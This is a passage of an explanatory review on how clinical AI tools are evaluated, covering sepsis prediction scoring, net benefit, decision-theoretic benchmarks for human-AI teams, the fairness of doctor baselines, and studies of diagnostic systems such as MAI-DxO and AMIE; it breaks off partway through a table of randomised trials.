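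Measured performance also depends on how researchers count predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored version 2 in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The common method gives each stay a single score, which is the highest from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest from the whole stay for everyone else. This method gave an AUC of 0.86.

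The method favours the model because it uses knowledge of when sepsis began. If a patient triggers false alarms on each of her first three days and develops sepsis on the fifth, two hours after another alert, the method discards the false alarms and records a success. The model also had much less time to raise false alarms about patients without sepsis, who stayed for a median of under five hours, compared with almost seven days for those with it.

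Clinicians don't know in advance when sepsis will begin, so Tuttle and colleagues also tested the model once an hour, starting two hours after admission. Each time, they took the highest recent score and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six by the first method. Many hospitals silence an alert for some hours after it goes off. When the researchers simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms had silenced the system in the hours when a warning would have been right.

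Other studies of single predictions found higher AUCs. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 in the Boston area, also looking eight hours ahead, and Wong and colleagues found between 0.75 and 0.85 looking 12 hours ahead. The hospitals in both studies had retrained the model on their own patients, while Tuttle and colleagues tested the standard version. Tuttle's team also calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results, so the tendency of sepsis to start early probably did not raise the model's score. That makes 0.62 a harsh figure, but it better reflects the question a nurse faces when an alert appears.

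A simple bedside score, like the one behind the alerts in the SCREEN trial, can also make the easy comparisons. Wong and colleagues write that version 2 outperforms three such scores, but they cite another study for this and didn't calculate the scores for their own patients. Accuracy figures from different hospitals are a poor substitute for testing both on the same patients, because the AUC of version 2 varied by 0.10 among the four health systems. A difference that large could easily hide or create an advantage over a simple score.

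*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a review, cites studies in which machine learning predicted sepsis 4 to 12 hours before conventional scores did. Those studies used old records, so doctors' orders may again have helped the models. A fair test would run the model and the score on the same patients, set both to raise the same number of alerts, and count only the cases each finds before the first order. Wong and colleagues came close to this when they compared the two Epic models on the same patients at the same sensitivity. Version 2 did better at every site.

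### Net benefit

The AUC also ignores the consequences of mistakes. Missing a case of sepsis is usually much worse than giving antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. Medical statisticians take this into account with a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p).

TP is the number of true positives (ill people who get treated), FP is the number of false positives (well people who get treated) and n is the number of people assessed. The term p is the risk of illness at which a doctor would be undecided about treating.

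The weight p/(1 − p) follows from that indecision. Let B be the benefit of treating an ill person and H the harm of treating a well one. At risk p, treatment has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. If the doctor is undecided, the two are equal, so H/B = p/(1 − p). A doctor who would treat at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

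In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and p is 10%. The model detects 80% of the ill patients and clears 70% of the well ones. Clinicians going by their own suspicion detect 75% and clear 80%.

| Who gets treated (all figures invented) | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 0.100 − 0.900/9 = 0 |
| Patients the model flags | 80 | 270 | 0.080 − 0.270/9 = 0.050 |
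| Patients the clinicians suspect | 75 | 180 | 0.075 − 0.180/9 = 0.055 |

The model's net benefit of 0.050 is equivalent to finding 50 ill patients per thousand with no false positives. Researchers who compare the model with treating everyone or no one will report that gain of 50. Compared with the clinicians, the model's net benefit is 5 per thousand lower, because it finds five more ill patients but leads to 90 more unnecessary treatments, which offset ten true positives.

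Researchers often plot net benefit over a range of values of p, which is called a decision curve. Dutta and colleagues did this for the sepsis model and compared it with treating everyone and treating no one. No emergency department follows either policy for sepsis, but their net benefit is easy to calculate, whereas clinicians' suspicion is usually missing from the data unless somebody asks for it.

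The formula doesn't account for timing either. A septic patient counts the same whether the model flags them seven hours before the doctor does or an hour after. Researchers can partly fix this by counting only the cases a model finds before clinicians act.

The example so far replaces the clinicians with the model, but an advisor works alongside them. If we assume that the clinicians and the model make their mistakes independently, which favors the model, the 1,000 patients fall into four groups.

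| Clinicians suspect illness | Model alerts | Ill | Well | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60 | 54 | 52.6% |
| Yes | No | 15 | 126 | 10.6% |
| No | Yes | 20 | 216 | 8.5% |
| No | No | 5 | 504 | 1.0% |

With p at 10%, the best policy is to treat the first two groups, which are the patients the clinicians already suspected. An alert raises the estimated risk of an unsuspected patient from about 3% to 8.5%, but this is still below 10%, so the decision doesn't change. The alert therefore has no value here, even for a doctor who uses it perfectly.

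The result depends on p. For a cheaper and safer treatment, where p might be 8%, treating the patients whom only the model flags becomes worthwhile, and the gain is about 1 per thousand. For a riskier treatment with p at 12%, leaving out the patients whom only the clinicians suspect becomes worthwhile, and the gain is about 2 per thousand. The gains would be even smaller if the model and the clinicians tended to make the same mistakes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* makes the general point that better scores on a fixed test are evidence of how valuable an AI's output is by itself, but its value for assistance depends on how useful it is when combined with what the person knows.

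### The best possible use of the advice

If a trial finds that an advisor didn't help, the advice may have contained nothing the doctors could have used, or they may have used it badly. In the first case the hospital needs a different model, and in the second it might need better training for the doctors or a better display. Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu and Jason Hartline have developed a way to distinguish the two cases by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker would have done in the same study.

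*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the decision whether to salt a parking lot before a cold night. Salting when there is no frost loses 10 points, failing to salt when there is frost loses 100, and the right decision loses none. The forecast low is always 5°C, but the forecast is more uncertain on some nights than others, so the risk of frost is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, each equally often.

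An ideal decision-maker who can't see the forecast knows only the average risk, 7.96%. Her best policy is never to salt, which scores −7.96 per night, the rational baseline. If she sees how uncertain each forecast is, she salts on the two riskier kinds of night, because salting is the better choice once the risk exceeds about 9%. Her average then rises to −5.69, the rational benchmark. The difference, 2.27 points, is the value of the information and the most anyone can gain from the forecast.

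Researchers can then place real people's scores on this scale. If people average −7.00, they have gained 0.96 of the available 2.27 points, or 42%. If they average below −7.96, they could have done better by ignoring the forecast, so their scores give no evidence that they got anything useful from it.

Now suppose the display shows only the expected temperature, which is 5°C every night. This is accurate but useless, so the benchmark equals the baseline and there is no point in blaming people for failing to improve. If the display shows the uncertainty and people still score −7.96, they had useful information and didn't benefit from it.

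The method can also separate two ways of using information badly. Some people don't tell the risky nights from the safe ones, so their decisions are unrelated to the forecast. Others tell them apart but act wrongly on the difference, for example by salting only when the risk is above 15%. To distinguish the two, the researchers calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do if she saw only the people's decisions. If she would do well, the people had extracted the information but failed to act on it properly.

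*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* applies the same idea to AI advice. The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always keeping the person's own answer or always taking the AI's. The benchmark is the score of someone who chooses between the two answers as well as possible in each case. In a reanalysed experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely higher than the baseline. The AI was so much better than the participants that their own answers had little to add, and no way of presenting its advice could have made the combination much better than the AI alone. In an experiment with law school admission questions, the participants and the AI together beat either alone but still scored far below the benchmark. The participants followed the AI's advice more often than they should have, but this lowered their score only slightly, and most of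 the shortfall from the benchmark came from following it on the wrong questions.

To find out whether an AI adds anything to what people already know, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, use the person's own decision as the starting point. The value of the AI's output is then

R(decision and AI output) − R(decision alone),

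where R is the best expected score that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. If the result is close to zero, either the output says little about the right answer or the person has already used the same information. For a hospital deciding whether to buy the AI, the two amount to the same thing.

Guo and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, using five image models and radiologists' written reports to predict the results of two blood tests. Each model added information that the reports lacked, and vice versa. That is encouraging, but the radiologists hadn't been asked to predict blood tests. They leave out of their reports things they saw but didn't think worth writing down, and this method counts all of those as the model's contribution.

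Their second case was a study in which members of the public tried to spot deepfakes (videos faked with AI). The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total value of the available information, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their judgments contained about 30%. A trial with an unaided control group would have shown that the AI helped, but only the benchmark shows that people missed more than half of the value they could have gained from it.

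Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether new information matters more than accuracy. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two equally accurate AIs. One AI used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so people couldn't interpret them, and the other used only facts people could interpret. The AI with the extra facts reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points and the other by 6.0. When the screen also highlighted where the AI had information that people's guesses had missed, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. The new information therefore helped mostly when people could see where it was.

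### Assumptions and objections

The ideal decision-maker knows exactly how the AI's output relates to the truth, but a doctor with a new tool doesn't. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that even a perfectly rational person may be unable to benefit from an AI if she is unsure how good it is. Benefiting is even harder when the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, as the paper found people and language models do. Doctors may therefore fall short of this ideal because they lack information about the tool, not because they reason poorly.

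Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition. The other 29 could still show that an AI changed people's accuracy, but not that people had used it badly.

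According to Hullman and colleagues, the benchmark provides a fixed standard for measuring how people deviate from ideal reasoning, and doesn't assume that they reason ideally. A more serious difficulty is that the benchmark needs a single scoring rule, just as net benefit needs a single p, but people may want different things. A patient who dreads side effects may reasonably refuse a treatment that another would accept. Small rewards also make it hard to tell why participants ignore a forecast. In the parking lot example, with the payments Wu and colleagues suggest, an ideal participant would earn 92 cents a night by ignoring the forecast and 94.3 cents by studying it, so a real participant who ignored it might have decided that the gain wasn't worth the effort.

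A yes-or-no decision hides how strongly the doctor suspected illness. If she was nearly sure about one patient and barely worried about another, but answered "yes" for both, the AI will get credit for a distinction she had already made. Asking doctors for the percentage chance of illness before they see the advice would reduce this error. The benchmark is also hard to estimate from free text or images. Almost every case is unique, and a flexible method can fit the data so closely that the ideal decision-maker seems to know every answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* uses an estimate of this kind for its main results, though its conclusions held up with a more cautious one.

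An AI that has read only the patient record can still help a doctor with access to the same record, because real doctors have a few minutes and may overlook the one result that matters. An ideal decision-maker who had read the whole record would gain nothing from any such AI, because she would already have drawn every conclusion the record supports. *ComplLLM* (2026) provides a direct example with research papers under review. A language model that already had each paper's full text and the reviewers' comments judged the papers better when it also received points that a second model had extracted from those same comments.

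Comparing an AI advisor with the raw data is worthwhile only if a real person has to read the data, and the same is true of AI summaries for people who oversee other AI systems. The result will then depend on how much time that person gets. A doctor with an hour to read a record may find everything the AI would have pointed out, but a doctor with three minutes probably won't.

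## Is a doctor working without help a fair comparison?

Studies of diagnostic AI often report that the software did as well as doctors, or better. The doctors' score depends on who they were, what they could see and look up, and how much time they had. Researchers set these conditions and can unintentionally make the doctors a weak baseline, as happens when a drug trial gives the older drug at too low a dose. These conditions rarely lower the AI's score, because its developers built it to work from the kind of data the study supplies.

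### Which doctors, and under what conditions?

Some doctors are much better than others at the same task. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely in how they interpret diagnostic mammograms* (2008) covers 123 radiologists who read mammograms taken because of a sign or symptom of breast cancer. The median radiologist detected 79% of the cancers, but the range was 27% to 100%. Some of that range is probably chance, since a radiologist who sees only a few cancers can easily miss most of them or none. Practice also seems to matter. In *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances*, 905 doctors read test sets of screening mammograms. Those who normally read fewer than 20 cases a week had an average AUC of 0.78, and those who read more than 200 had 0.87. An AI with an AUC of 0.82 would therefore look better or worse than doctors depending on which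 of these groups it was compared with.

Researchers also choose whose score to report. The average suits a hospital where each case goes to whoever is free. A few very poor readers can pull the average down, though, and then the median better represents the typical doctor. The best reader is a useful comparator only if the hospital could send its cases to her. Picking the top scorer after the test also overstates her ability, because luck probably contributed to her score.

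The cases in a study may differ from those in practice. In *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems*, Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues reviewed 37 studies that tested clinicians with and without AI. In the median study, 44% of cases had the disease. A realistic sample from a screening programme would contain very few cancers, so researchers add more, which makes false alarms look less important than they are. In *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of AI on lung cancer screening. Readers with AI caught 3 to 15 percentage points more of the cancers and wrongly flagged 6 to 8 points more of the people without cancer. If 0.5% of those screened have cancer, using AI in a million screenings would find 150 to 750 more cancers and put 59,700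 to 79,600 more people under unnecessary surveillance, which is at best about 80 people for each extra cancer.

Doctors in studies often know less about the patient than they would in the clinic. Nuutinen and Leskelä (2023), in *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, found that 22 of 29 studies gave clinicians no medical history or other test results. Radiologists in the clinic can also often compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies find that this reduces false alarms without changing how many cancers radiologists detect. If the AI receives only the current image, withholding the earlier ones from radiologists gives both the same information, which is fair for comparing how well they read single images. It is less fair if a hospital wants to know whether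 the AI outperforms its own radiologists, who will have the earlier images.

In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases alone and then again on the same day with a language model's suggestions. They couldn't look anything up between the two rounds, because otherwise an improvement might have come from a textbook rather than the AI. But a doctor who suspects a rare disease would normally look it up, so the measured gain includes whatever an ordinary search would have contributed.

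The gain can be small when the control group keeps its usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. All of them had conventional references, and half also had a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the difference was not significant. The trial had no group without references, so it can't show how much larger the gain would have been against doctors working from memory.

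Time and familiarity with the software also affect the result, but studies often don't report them. Of the 29 studies Nuutinen and Leskelä reviewed, one reported how long the test lasted and five reported any training beforehand. Doctors who don't know how to use an AI will benefit less from it, which makes the AI look worse. The AI looks better if the doctors' unaided work suffers because they have to do it on an unfamiliar screen.

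### How a reader study works

Researchers usually compare radiologists with and without AI in a multi-reader multi-case study. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires this design for evaluating imaging tests before they go on sale. The researchers collect old scans for which they have a reference standard, such as a biopsy result. They recruit several radiologists and don't tell them how many scans show disease. Each radiologist reads scans with and without the AI, in random order. In a fully crossed design every radiologist reads every scan, while in a split-plot design each group of radiologists reads its own share of them.

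Because the same person reads the same scan with and without help, differences between good and poor readers or easy and hard scans largely cancel out. Studies can therefore be small, and many are very small. The median number of clinicians was four in Vasey and colleagues' review and six in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*. Five radiologists who read 200 scans each produce 1,000 readings, but the readings aren't independent, since all five can miss the same faint tumour. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* pooled such studies without correcting for this, because none had published the necessary data. Its confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

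A reader who sees a scan twice may remember it, so researchers usually leave a gap between the two readings, called a washout period. In Nuutinen and Leskelä's review it ranged from a few hours to two months, and they cite a recommendation of at least two weeks. But readers may gain experience or change their criteria during a long gap.

The order of the readings matters as well. In sequential reading, the radiologist judges a scan alone, then sees the AI's output and can revise her answer. In independent reading, she reads the scan with and without the AI in separate sessions. In the crossover version of independent reading, half the readings in the first session are with the AI and half without, and each scan gets the opposite treatment in the second session.

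Suppose doctors read scans correctly 70% of the time and the AI's advice truly adds 5 percentage points. Also suppose that a second look at a scan adds 2 points by itself, and that practice adds 3 points in any later session.

| Order of reading (all figures invented) | Without AI | With AI | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, in one session | 70% | 77% | 7 points |
| Separate sessions, always without AI first | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
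| Separate sessions, always with AI first | 73% | 75% | 2 points |
| Crossover, half starting each way | 71.5% | 76.5% | 5 points |

Only the crossover cancels out the effect of practice, which helps the assisted readings in one half of the study and the unassisted readings in the other. It can still understate the gain from the AI if readers apply what they learned from it to their unassisted readings.

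Sequential reading counts the benefit of a second look as part of the AI's benefit. That may suit a hospital that plans to use the software this way, although the hospital could also ask its radiologists to look twice without buying anything. Sequential reading can also understate the AI's benefit if readers are reluctant to change an answer they have already given. Vasey and colleagues found that studies more often reported an improvement when readers saw the AI's output only after judging the case themselves. A second-look effect would produce this pattern, but the studies also differed in other ways.

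Researchers can check how much readers change their answers without any advice. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, readers first scored breast images sequentially. Four weeks later, they scored 450 cases with the AI's output and 50 without it. Seeing the output again can't have caused any change in those 50. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* compared experienced readers' interpretations of each colon scan without help, with the software's marks visible from the start, and with the marks added after a first reading. The order was random, with at least a month between readings of the same scan.

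Such careful designs are uncommon. Of the eight reader studies in Geppert and colleagues' review, only one had readers do half their cases with AI and half without in each session. Three always began with the unaided reading, and one showed the processed images immediately after the originals. The other three compared different people. In one of these, two radiographers with no experience of reporting chest CT scans used the AI, and the study compared their readings with experienced radiologists' original clinical reports. The result mixes the effect of the software with the effect of the difference in training.

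### Doctors behave differently in a laboratory

Reader studies also assume that radiologists read in an experiment much as they do at work. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) tested this in *The "laboratory" effect*. Nine experienced radiologists rated mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, they had performed significantly better in the clinic, and their results there had varied less between readers.

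Radiologists may perform worse in an experiment than at work. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* points out that radiologists in an experiment know a mistake will have no legal, financial or psychological consequences. They may also lack images they would have at work (in that study, side views of the chest). The stakes don't affect an AI's output, so a laboratory comparison between radiologists and AI probably favours the AI. When a study compares the same radiologists with and without AI, both sets of readings come from the laboratory, so some of the effect should cancel out. It won't cancel completely if less careful reading leaves more mistakes for the AI to catch.

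Vasey and colleagues' review gives some support to this worry. Across all the studies they reviewed, half of the results with a significance test showed an improvement with AI. In the six studies with realistic patients and the usual clinical information, only 4 of 20 results did. But six small studies could easily miss a real benefit, and the review covers only software tested before mid-2019.

*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026), a newer review, covers only imaging AI tested where patients receive care, such as community clinics. In 13 of the 20 studies, the AI allowed non-specialist staff to do work that normally requires a specialist. In places without specialists, the real alternative is the same staff working without the AI, so a specialist is a demanding comparator. But 14 of the 20 studies were at high or very high risk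 of bias, and none measured what happened to patients.

### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

The most striking result against unaided doctors comes from Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case report answers the questions, and another marks the diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play five doctors, one of whom proposes diagnoses while another argues against the leading diagnosis.

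The researchers recruited 21 physicians in the US and UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. Each attempted about 36 of the 56 newest cases. They were right 19.9% of the time and ordered tests and visits costing $2,963 per case. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, was right 79.9% of the time at $2,396 per case, or 85.5% at $7,184. The AI's figures cover all 304 cases, but AI systems tended to do better on the newest 56, so the difference in cases probably doesn't exaggerate the gap.

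In its summary, Microsoft says the AI was four times as accurate as the physicians, meaning the average physician. The best one scored 41%, about half the AI's score. Some of that 41% was probably luck, because even if all 21 physicians had been equally good, with a 20% chance of getting each of 36 cases right, we would expect the highest score to be around 33%. The best physician's real ability was therefore probably below 41%, and the AI is ahead whether we compare it with the average physician or the best.

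The researchers told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information. The published cases are online, so a search might have found the answer. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that doctors normally have such tools, textbooks and colleagues to consult, and that generalists would refer many of these patients to specialists. They call their physician figures a first-order approximation and argue that the results still suggest possible gains, especially for clinicians in remote or poorly equipped places. They also write that it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range of these cases, and ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams.

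That question matters here because MAI-DxO imitates a team, and its most accurate version combines the answers of several such teams, while each physician it was compared with was a generalist working alone. The researchers had also developed the system on the other 248 cases, whereas the physicians never learned whether their answers were right. This second advantage can't explain much, since o3 with a simple prompt and no orchestration was right 78.6% of the time. The study is good evidence that the AI was far better at solving these cases than a lone generalist without references, but it doesn't show whether the AI would improve such patients' care. The hospitals that treated these patients would presumably score close to 100%, because the answer key is the published final diagnoses, though we don't know how much time and money those diagnoses took. The cases also include no healthy patients,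 so the study couldn't measure false alarms.

### AMIE and the text chat

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with Google's AMIE, a language model system trained for medical conversations, on both diagnosis and talking to patients. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios. Each actor consulted AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialist physicians rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

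Physicians don't normally take a patient's history by typing. The physicians in the study had two practice sessions and worked under a time limit, whereas AMIE had trained on thousands of simulated conversations. Tu and colleagues agree that the study doesn't represent usual practice, even for remote consultations, and that the physicians might have done better with proper training. They defend text chat as the way most people use language models, and they consider the comparison fair in that both sides had the same restriction.

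An analysis in "Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI" suggests that the text interface matters less for diagnosis than one might expect. AMIE's diagnoses were about as accurate when it worked from transcripts of the physicians' consultations as when it worked from its own. The physicians had evidently obtained the information they needed despite having to type, but they interpreted it less well than AMIE did. They also listed about five possible diagnoses on average, while AMIE listed ten, which helps when a correct answer counts anywhere on the list. AMIE was still more accurate when only the first diagnosis counted.

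The objection is much stronger for the ratings of empathy and communication. Physicians couldn't use their voices or faces, and AMIE's replies were longer, which may have made them seem to reflect more effort. In a follow-up on treatment over several simulated visits, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE's plans were at least as good as the physicians' overall. Its lead was clearest at the first visit and narrowed later. The lead could have narrowed because the physicians were getting used to the format, or because more information was available at later visits.

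### Comparisons with doctors in real clinics

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) have since tested a newer version of AMIE with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. For the 98 who kept the appointment, physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans against those of the patient's own clinician. The ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were rated significantly more practical and cost-effective.

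The clinicians in this study had ordinary working conditions, including medical records and, for trainees, a supervisor. They also had AMIE's help, because the researchers sent them the chat and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the visit (though 16 of the 60 who filled in a survey hadn't had a chance to read them). Because the study had no control group, it can't show how the clinicians would have done without AMIE. Comparing its results with those of the earlier experiment is also risky, because the patients, the underlying model and the doctors' interface all changed.

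AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, but this figure has a similar weakness. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, and in many of these the reference standard was the clinician's own judgment. A clinician who had read AMIE's list could have taken the diagnosis from it, and the list would then count as correct.

A randomised trial with usual care as the control condition avoids these problems. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test AMIE as a cardiology assistant. The Kenyan trial also used it, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 2,000 of these consultations. The odds that the notes contained an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the AI, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher.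 Yet the trial couldn't establish that fewer treatments failed. Better notes may reflect better decisions or just fuller documentation, so a study that scores only written plans could find a large advantage over unaided clinicians even when patients would notice little difference.

### A checklist for human baselines

AI companies and researchers compare their models with people in many fields besides medicine. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these comparisons are often too careless and too poorly documented to support claims of "super-human" performance. They drew on measurement research to recommend how to design, carry out and report a human baseline. They then turned these recommendations into a checklist, applied it to 115 published baselines and found shortcomings in the methods.

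*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a separate standard for reports on what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks how many people took the human test, what qualifications they had, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how, if at all, their test differed from the AI's. The table sorts questions like these by Wei and colleagues' three stages and answers them for the Microsoft study.

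| Stage | Question | Nori and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Who took part? | 21 generalists, on cases that often need a specialist |
| Design | Did both sides get the same cases? | Physicians got 56 and the AI got those plus 248 others |
| Carrying out | What could participants use? | No search engines, language models or other online sources |
| Carrying out | How much time did they have? | No limit, but a request to complete as many cases as possible; 11.8 minutes per case on average |
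| Carrying out | Was the interface the same? | Yes, a text exchange with the same language model |
| Reporting | Whose score is given? | The average and the best, on the same measure as the AI's |
| Reporting | Do the researchers discuss the differences from practice? | Yes, including the missing references, colleagues and specialists |

The reporting is good. The researchers describe exactly how they restricted the physicians, though not how they recruited them. The weak points are in the design. Although the researchers disclose them, we still don't know how physicians would have scored with their usual resources.

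Researchers could measure how much of the AI's lead came from Microsoft's ban on outside help by comparing two groups of physicians on recent, unpublished cases. One group would have search engines, reference works and a colleague to call, while the other would work under Microsoft's rules. Because the cases would be unpublished, the first group couldn't look up the answers online.

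## Should assisted doctors also be compared with the AI alone?

A hospital with a diagnostic AI can give it to its doctors or, in principle, let it decide without them. A trial of doctors with and without the AI can show augmentation, meaning that the AI helps the doctors. To test for synergy, researchers also need to know how the AI performs alone on the same cases. They often leave this comparison out, but when they include it, the AI alone often scores higher than the doctors who use it.

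### Two averages from 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Some tested doctors, and others tested students or paid online workers. Each experiment reported results for people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI.

The experiments used different measures of performance, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale, Hedges' g:

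g = J × (average with AI − average of the comparator) ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the overestimation of differences in small samples. A g of 0.5 means that people with the AI scored about half a standard deviation above the comparator. The researchers calculated g twice for each of 370 results, once against people alone and once against either people alone or the AI alone, whichever had the better average in that experiment.

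People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but they fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). On average, there was augmentation but no synergy. Two tasks from one of the experiments show how both results can be true. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, and participants used the same interface.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Gain over people alone | Gain over the better of the two |
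|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

When people are better than the AI, as with the birds, both calculations compare people with AI to people alone, so the two gains are the same. The whole difference between +0.64 and −0.23 therefore comes from results where the AI was better. In those results, people with AI scored 0.74 above people alone and 0.54 below the AI alone. Where people were better, people with AI scored 0.46 above people alone.

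The −0.23 therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose to study. It is roughly the weighted average of −0.54 and +0.46 if the AI was better in about 70% of the results. If the AI had been better in only 40%, the average would be slightly above zero. A hospital would learn more from finding out whether its doctors or the AI are better at its own task than from the overall average.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at noticing when the AI is wrong. This would matter a lot, because people made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, but it remains a hypothesis because nobody randomly assigned experiments to have strong or weak participants. Results also differed by type of task. When people with AI chose between fixed options, they scored 0.27 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When they created something,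 such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 higher, although with only 34 such results the gain could be due to chance.

Both averages may be somewhat off. Small experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which may mean that disappointing ones went unpublished and that 0.64 is too high. The comparison with the better side may be off because the researchers used the same scores to pick the better side and to judge the combination against it. If people and the AI are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the higher score will overstate their true ability by nearly 3 points on average, and an equally good combination will seem to fall short. This bias matters when the two sides are close. It can't explain much of the shortfall where the AI was better, because there the AI was, very roughly, 1.3 standard deviations ahead of people alone.

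Most experiments are also too short for people to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same data and found more synergy where participants both saw explanations from the AI and learned how their decisions had turned out. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a one-hour experiment could understate how well a doctor would do after a year with the same tool, provided she finds out what happened to her patients.

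### Newer studies with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents search for new studies of generative AI, extract the numbers and update the averages. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, people with AI scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone. The pattern is the same as in the earlier experiments, even though the AI is much more capable and almost all of the studies are different.

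This time the two averages don't come from the same data. The first covers 451 experiments, but only 54 of them also tested the AI alone, and experimenters may have been more likely to include that test when they expected the AI to win. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20, which is still statistically significant. The automated extraction could also contain errors. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. When a second AI agent re-examined a sample of the decisions about which papers to include, it disagreed with 17% of those where it couldn't get the full text.

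In the newer data, synergy was greater when people and the AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on all of it, which suggests that dividing the work could improve the combination. The 2024 review included only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to tell whether it helped. Most medical advisors don't divide the work; the AI and the doctor each make a full diagnosis, and the doctor then chooses.

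### Trials with doctors

Three randomised trials of language models also scored the model alone. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians with and without GPT-4 on six written cases. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same six cases with 70 other physicians and a version of GPT-4 customised for working with doctors. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, on ten difficult kidney cases.

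| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74%, with references | 76% | 92% |
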